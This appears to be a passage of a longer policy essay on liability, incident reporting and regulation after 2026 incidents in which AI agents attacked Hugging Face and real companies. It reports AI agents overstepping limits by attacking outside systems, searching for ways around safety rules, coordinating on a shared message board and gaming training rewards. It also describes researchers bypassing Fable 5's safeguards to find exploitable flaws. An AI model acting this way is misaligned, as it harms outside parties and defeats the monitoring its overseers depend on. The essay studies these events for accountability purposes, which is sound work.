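A better argument is that some of the models were already on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company during Anthropic's tests. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and under its preamble they should also manage risks throughout a model's life. A regulator could reasonably argue that these duties still apply when a developer tests a model it already sells. This argument would not cover a prototype that was not yet on the market.

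The Commission may soon have to take a position. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Even if the exemption applies, it does not suspend other laws. A company that hacks a European hospital during a test could still be prosecuted or sued for negligence under the law of the country where the hospital is located.

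### Reports, audits and an independent investigator

A lawsuit begins with someone's accusation. Several American states also require developers to report incidents or submit to audits, whether or not anyone sues.

| Law or proposal | What the developer has to do | Who works out the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days | Mainly the developer |
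| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Mainly the developer |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Undergo an independent audit every year | Nobody in particular, as audits are annual |
| Proposed accident investigator | Give investigators records, staff and models after a serious incident | The investigator |

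A reporting deadline makes it harder to conceal an incident, but the developer still writes the first account. If Anthropic had reported the attacks within 15 days of finding them, its report would probably have contained the explanation the company withdrew in September. California also exempts these reports from public records requests.

SB 53's definitions may leave out important cases. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, and the Hugging Face attack did neither. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A company could argue for a long time about whether its incident qualified.

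Audits are better for finding bad habits before an accident than for explaining the accident afterward. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI had no clear rule about who could stop a test. But an annual check is a poor way to establish why hundreds of agents did something in July, because records may disappear and the company may change the models before the check takes place.

Some people therefore want an AI equivalent of the NTSB. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman was calling for a "National Algorithms Safety Board" by 2017, and critics of OpenAI's arrangement with METR and Redwood Research revived the idea after the Hugging Face attack. Besides the NTSB's legal powers, the investigator would need to be able to run the model, with enough computing power to repeat an incident hundreds of times. Unlike the NTSB, which can examine wreckage in a hangar, it might have to work inside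 the developer's systems or take custody of an extremely valuable and dangerous model.

### Would companies stop telling the truth?

Wider liability may make companies less candid. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, and LASST quoted it in a lawsuit five weeks later. A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably advise it to publish less.

Aviation deals with this problem by separating learning from punishment. By international agreement, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. American law bars claimants from using the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. They can still sue and use much of the NTSB's factual material, but they have to prove fault themselves.

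Pilots and other aviation workers can also report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. The FAA generally may not use these reports to punish them, and it waives some penalties for people who report an accidental violation within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar system for AI could protect an engineer who reports an agent's message board, without protecting a company that then does nothing about it.

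This answers the objection well, but it has limits. Despite these protections, Boeing did not tell the FAA about its ten-second simulator test, which came to light only when Congress investigated. Legal protection from punishment may encourage employees to speak up, but a manufacturer may still stay silent to protect its sales. Confidential reporting would therefore have to come with a legal power to demand records, as it does in aviation.

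Liability can also encourage disclosure if the law penalises silence. Under the EU directive, a developer that withholds evidence in Marta's case risks having its product presumed defective. OpenAI may also benefit from its candour, because a judge deciding whether it needs court supervision could consider what it has already admitted and fixed.

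## Would unclear causes keep a misaligned AI system in use?

A lawsuit over an AI incident can take years, and the model involved can stay in use the whole time. If nobody agrees on why the model misbehaved, its developer may be able to make a small repair and carry on selling it. The argument goes like this:

1. When a misaligned model does harm, the harm has several but-for causes.
2. The developer holds most of the evidence about which ones mattered.
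3. Each cause suggests a different remedy. Misuse calls for tighter control over who can use the model, misconfiguration for better isolation, and misalignment for retraining or withdrawal.
4. While people dispute the cause, the developer can choose the cheapest remedy that fits a believable explanation.
5. Retraining and withdrawal cost the most, so the model stays in use with its flaw.

Unclear causes could keep a misaligned AI system in use even if nobody lies. Suppose a shipping company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. A clerk tells the agent to "clear everything by morning". The agent isn't allowed to approve large payments, so it finds a manager's password in a shared file, logs in as her and approves 40 payments she had rejected.

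The clerk's instruction, the stray password and the agent's willingness to use it were each necessary for the incident. Warning the clerk takes almost no effort, and moving the password takes ten minutes. Retraining the model could take months and would affect every other customer. So the company moves the password, and the agent remains just as willing to get round the next obstacle.

The second step fits the first weeks after the Hugging Face attack well. Three days after OpenAI admitted its part, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later helped investigate the attack, posted a list of 13 things he wanted to know. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that Penligent, a security company, listed eight things OpenAI had not disclosed, including what task the models had been given and how they got out. Hugging Face could work out how the agents had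 entered its systems, but only OpenAI could answer most of the other questions.

### Would customers want the model withdrawn?

Other businesses that use the same payment agent have a reason to blame the password rather than the model. If the password was at fault, they can check their own shared files and carry on, but a fault in the model may mean replacing a system that their staff depend on. BP's rivals had a similar reason to blame BP's well design after Deepwater Horizon.

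Blaming the model would help the shipping company recover its money from the developer, but the company might then lose the agent. A company that has already dismissed the clerks who used to do the work may prefer to accept some blame and keep the agent.

Developers' rules on retiring models give some idea of how disruptive a withdrawal is. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal concerns require less. Anthropic promises at least 60 days in *Model deprecations*. Both companies advise customers to test a replacement during that time.

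Still, replacing an AI model is much easier than replacing an aircraft. Developers release new models every few months, and a customer can often switch with modest changes to its software. Customers will probably defend a flawed model most strongly when it has no close substitute, or when they suspect every substitute has the same flaw.

### What happened to the models

The 2026 incidents offer a small test of the argument, because three of the models involved had different fates.

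| Model | Part in the incidents | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research model | Led the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI deactivated it and locked it away |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 5 per cent of the agents in that attack, and two actions in AISI's test | Stayed on sale, at a lower price |
| Claude Mythos 5 | One of Anthropic's incidents, and 17 of the 19 actions in AISI's test | Stayed available to approved organisations, alongside newer versions |

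By 28 July, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model and blocked its own researchers from using it, four weeks before publishing a full explanation of the attack. An unclear cause therefore did not keep this model in use. But OpenAI had never planned to sell it, and no customer lost anything.

GPT-5.6 Sol had paying customers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model's page for software developers, advertises price cuts of 20 per cent for text sent to the model and 33 per cent for text it produces, lasting until at least 21 November. The model is not on OpenAI's list of planned retirements, which includes notices issued as late as 10 November, so OpenAI has apparently not used its safety exception to withdraw it.

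Anthropic lists Mythos 5 as "active", which it defines as fully supported and recommended for use, and does not plan to retire it before June 2027. On 30 November it retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not involved in these incidents. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones, so an ordinary shortage of computing power led it to retire a model that it might have kept in use after serious misconduct.

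But Anthropic is gradually replacing Mythos 5. It released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites security teams to apply for the two newer versions but does not mention applications for Mythos 5. A developer that replaces its models this quickly may never have to declare one defective, because customers move to the next version, which may still have the same flaw.

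OpenAI may have withdrawn the research model because it behaved worst, or because withdrawing it was cheap. Mythos 5, which had customers, stayed in use even though it behaved worst in both Anthropic's and AISI's comparisons. This favours the second explanation, but it is only one case, and Anthropic may weigh behaviour against cost differently from OpenAI.

### Can a company admit misalignment and withdraw nothing?

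If the argument is right, developers will avoid blaming misalignment, because it leads to the most expensive remedies. In July Anthropic did call its incidents mainly an operational failure. But by the end of August both companies had publicly blamed misalignment, and neither had announced that it was withdrawing a model from customers. If a developer can admit misalignment and keep selling its product, it has much less need to shift the blame.

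The third step of the argument is therefore too simple. A developer can respond to misalignment by building better barriers around the current model and changing the training only for the next one. OpenAI's usual product set-up prevented most of the attacks in its later experiments. Anthropic built a classifier, a small AI system that monitors for attempts to escape a test, blocks them and alerts a person.

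Retraining is also easier before a model is released. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, was learning to win rewards without doing its tasks properly. It threw away three days of training, corrected the faulty tasks and resumed from an earlier copy. Once thousands of businesses rely on a model, its developer has a much stronger reason to settle for a barrier instead of retraining it.

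Both companies did make sacrifices. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. On 26 August OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Anthropic stopped its riskier training tasks for several weeks. These pauses delayed future models but took nothing away from existing customers.

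This choice has a decent defence. The agents attacked outsiders during tests with the usual safeguards switched off, and AISI said that its set-up did not reflect commercial use, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Ordinary customers get GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards on. If those safeguards work as well as OpenAI's experiments suggest, fixing the tests may have been more useful than removing the product.

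The defence is weaker for Mythos 5. Anthropic's approved partners also run it without the safeguards that block hacking, because they use it to find security flaws. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing rules for how these partners should use it. The public can buy the same underlying model, with strong safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.

Some of OpenAI's critics also gave explanations that would leave its models in use. Cris Thomas, a security advocate at the software company Semgrep, told Infosecurity Magazine that the AI "didn't rent the servers" or decide to continue after the warning signs, and that humans did. He was right to hold OpenAI responsible. But if people hear only that the staff ran a careless test, the obvious remedy is a more careful test, not a change to the model.

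### When doubt counts against the company

The fourth step assumes that a product is more likely to stay in use when the cause of a failure is unclear. Whether that is true depends on who has the burden of proof. Regulators in China and Europe grounded the 737 MAX before anyone knew why the second aircraft had crashed, and under the EU's new liability rules a court can sometimes presume a defect that nobody can explain. Where regulators and courts can act this way, a company with a clear explanation and a tested repair is better off than one that says it is still investigating.

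An unexplained flaw would be a particular problem for an AI developer if a regulator required a repair before allowing the model back into use. Boeing could show the FAA new software that compared two sensors. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, so it could show that later models behaved better in tests, but not that it had found and removed the cause.

OpenAI has adopted a rule of this kind for its own research. When its monitors raise one of their most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the staff on call saw no need to stop the test. The rule covers activity inside OpenAI, not the models its customers use.

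The US government can also act first. On 12 June 2026 it barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, using export controls meant to protect national security. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that Anthropic shut off both models completely that night. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), it complained that the government's letter "did not provide specific details" of the concern.

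*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account of what followed. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could do the same, so it considered the danger minor. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

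A government took two leading models away from their users for more than two weeks while people disputed how serious the problem was. This is strong evidence against the idea that doubt always keeps a product in use. However, the government was worried about misuse, and a better filter was enough to satisfy it. Anthropic's announcements about its Mythos models show no similar suspension after the July incidents, in which the model itself chose to attack real people.

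OpenAI had a similar experience that summer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday*, government pressure led the company to release GPT-5.6 only to selected partners at first, and the Department of Commerce approved the public launch after further tests. OpenAI complained that the delay kept the best tools from developers and companies. The Decoder noted that there were still no binding standards for releasing such models, which made it hard to predict when the government would step in.

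### How Cruise lost its permits

Robotaxis show what can happen when a company does need permission to operate. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the car pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries, and the other driver fled.

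Cruise could truthfully say that a human driver had caused the first collision and that its own car would not otherwise have hit the pedestrian. The company stressed this to journalists and showed some of them a video that ended before its car dragged her.

The next day, Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The DMV later said the video it saw also ended at the first stop, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned what happened next. It learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video at the meeting.

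The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video but had internet problems. The staff had decided to let the video "speak for itself" and did not point out the dragging, although more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that the staff had set out to deceive the DMV.

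On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. It said the cars were not safe enough for public use and Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars to correct the software that had made the car pull over, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. A year later Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

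The DMV might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had told it everything. A Cruise car had driven off with a person underneath it, and in August the DMV had already asked the company to halve its fleet after a crash with a fire engine. But Cruise could fix its software with an update more quickly than it could persuade regulators to believe its next report.

General Motors also cited growing competition and the cost of expanding as reasons to give up. One competitor, Waymo, kept its driverless cars on the same streets and later expanded to more cities. The technology therefore stayed in use even though the DMV's decision removed one company's cars.

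The case shows that blaming someone else can fail even when the accusation is correct. None of what followed would have happened without the driver who fled, but his actions did not explain why the Cruise car started moving again. A company that mentions only the cause that suits it risks much more blame when someone finds the other cause.

AI developers face less of this risk, because most of them don't need a permit that a regulator can suspend. OpenAI also did better than Cruise by announcing its part in the Hugging Face attack within a day of discovering it. But an AI company can still be sued over what it tells the public. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI partly for misleading people about how safely it ran its tests.

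### Are AI companies repeating old mistakes?

The discussion so far has been about disputes over what caused each incident. Kroll, Smart and colleagues argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* (July 2026) that people should look instead at the organisation around the technology. The title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, in which he attacked the car industry for blaming crashes on reckless drivers. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for an AI model's performance.

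Kroll and colleagues argue that people in the organisations behind disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl knew about the hazards but did not act on them, so these disasters were not freak accidents. They draw six lessons that they think AI developers have not learned, and most of these apply to the 2026 incidents.

| Lesson | An earlier example | Something similar in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | The Challenger space shuttle | Anthropic's tests before release missed how badly Mythos 5 could behave |
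| Incentives favour growth over safety | The 737 MAX | Anthropic chose a more usable version of Mythos 5 that had less training in accepting failure |
| Constant hurry uses up safety margins | Chernobyl | Anthropic created training tasks faster than it could check them |
| Bad news does not reach the top | Silicon Valley Bank | OpenAI's leaders did not know about the agents' message board |
| Safe parts can make an unsafe system | Chernobyl | Agents meant to work alone combined through a shared software store |
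| Operators take the blame | Uber's safety driver | No clear equivalent, since neither company publicly blamed individual staff |

Silicon Valley Bank is an unusual case because its risk department found, in a stress test, that a rise in interest rates could badly damage the bank. The department then changed the assumptions in its model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen.

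By spring 2026 Anthropic's automated checks were flagging faulty training tasks faster than staff could deal with them. In April the company stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks. It later discovered that human reviewers had dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms, so some faulty tasks had stayed in use too long. Anthropic suspects that such tasks contributed to the July incidents.

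Kroll and colleagues also acknowledge the limits of an internal critic. Engineers warned that it was too cold to launch Challenger, but the launch went ahead. An organisation needs to have "agreed beforehand to treat this concern as decisive" instead of arguing about it each time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is such a commitment, although nobody outside the company can yet say how well staff follow it.

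The analogy with older disasters has a serious weakness, because the choice of AI model can matter a great deal even when the surrounding system stays the same. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" as such, and treat work on alignment as an attempt to improve one component. But when AISI put different models into the same scenarios, with the same surrounding system, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code far more often than Opus 5.

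Unlike most components, an AI agent can also look for a way around the safety rules, as OpenAI's agents did. Chernobyl's control rods had a dangerous flaw, but they did not do this. An engineer who calculates how often a barrier will fail by chance may therefore badly overestimate how well it will hold against agents that search for its weak points and share what they find.

Some of the history in *Unsafe at any AUC* is also too simple. INSAG concluded that the Chernobyl operators broke the rules by leaving too few control rods in the core, but the paper says that investigators did not find that operators had departed from procedure. Because Kroll and colleagues chose organisations that had suffered disasters, they can't show how many organisations were just as rushed and secretive but had no accident.

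These objections do not absolve the developers. A flawed model and a badly run organisation can both be but-for causes of an incident, and a company that fixes only one has a good chance of another incident. The paper is most useful as a warning about badly run organisations, and less useful for deciding whether a particular model is fit to use.

### Do warning shots change policy?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", meaning an event that reveals a much greater danger while there is still time to act. People who worry about AI had argued for years about whether such an event would change anything.

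*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) argued that an early AI disaster probably wouldn't do much to make governments restrain AI. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, based this on the Covid-19 pandemic. He thought the pandemic should have led governments to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Only a few researchers wanted to do this work, often with public money, yet governments had not banned it even after a pandemic that killed millions. Soares reasoned that they would find it much harder to restrain AI, which has enormous commercial interests behind it.

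Readers of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum raised several objections. One pointed out that governments had acted firmly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and before the millennium bug had done any damage. This reader thought a response was more likely when the harm was sudden, decision-makers felt personally at risk and a workable plan already existed. Another suggested that a warning shot might persuade the leading AI laboratories to slow down even if governments did nothing. A British reader had found it fairly easy to influence pandemic policy.

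Soares's example is also slightly out of date. In May 2025, President Trump restricted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The order came more than five years after the pandemic began and fell well short of the worldwide ban Soares had in mind, so the example is now better evidence of a slow and partial response than of no response.

Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus that caused the COVID-19 pandemic came from an animal or a laboratory. An animal origin suggests controls on the wildlife trade, while a laboratory leak suggests controls on research. Because the cause is unclear, each side can reject the other's remedy without denying that the pandemic was a disaster.

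A reader of a later essay, *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, made a similar point about AI by quoting the writer Gwern Branwen. Gwern wrote that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because what alarms one person will look to another like a minor bug that a company can easily fix. The essay itself says that several earlier warning shots had no effect because even experts could not agree on what was happening. *Preparing for a warning shot* concludes that people should plan for ambiguous events.

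Others thought some behaviour would be too blatant to explain away. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a model that subverts security measures in a way that only misalignment and an attempt to escape could explain. The Hugging Face attack came close to this scenario, and OpenAI itself called the agents' actions misaligned. But the agents were apparently trying to pass a test rather than escape permanently, so OpenAI could describe them more mildly in July as "hyperfocused".

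The response in 2026 was larger than Soares's essay would suggest, at least among the laboratories. In July, AI company staff signed a letter calling for more coordination on "pacing", which means limiting how quickly developers make AI more powerful. Anthropic said some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed. On 31 August, the company called on the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing as soon as possible.

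One commenter on Soares's essay had mentioned a prediction market that gave only a 7 per cent chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. The letter suggests that this was too low. But many people at Anthropic had worried about these dangers long before July, so their signatures are weaker evidence of changed minds than sceptics' signatures would be.

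The laboratories later made more specific proposals. According to The Next Web, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested on 30 November that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. They proposed measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI.

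Kaplan also objected, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to manipulate, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that it had rewarded cheating during that stage of training, so a badly chosen limit could encourage the kind of training that may have contributed to the Hugging Face attack.

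Developers could agree to limit capabilities without settling why the agents attacked Hugging Face, which is an advantage over remedies that depend on an explanation. But these limits are still proposals, and competing companies would have to keep to them. The proposals also concern how fast to build the next models, so even a successful agreement might leave GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 in use.
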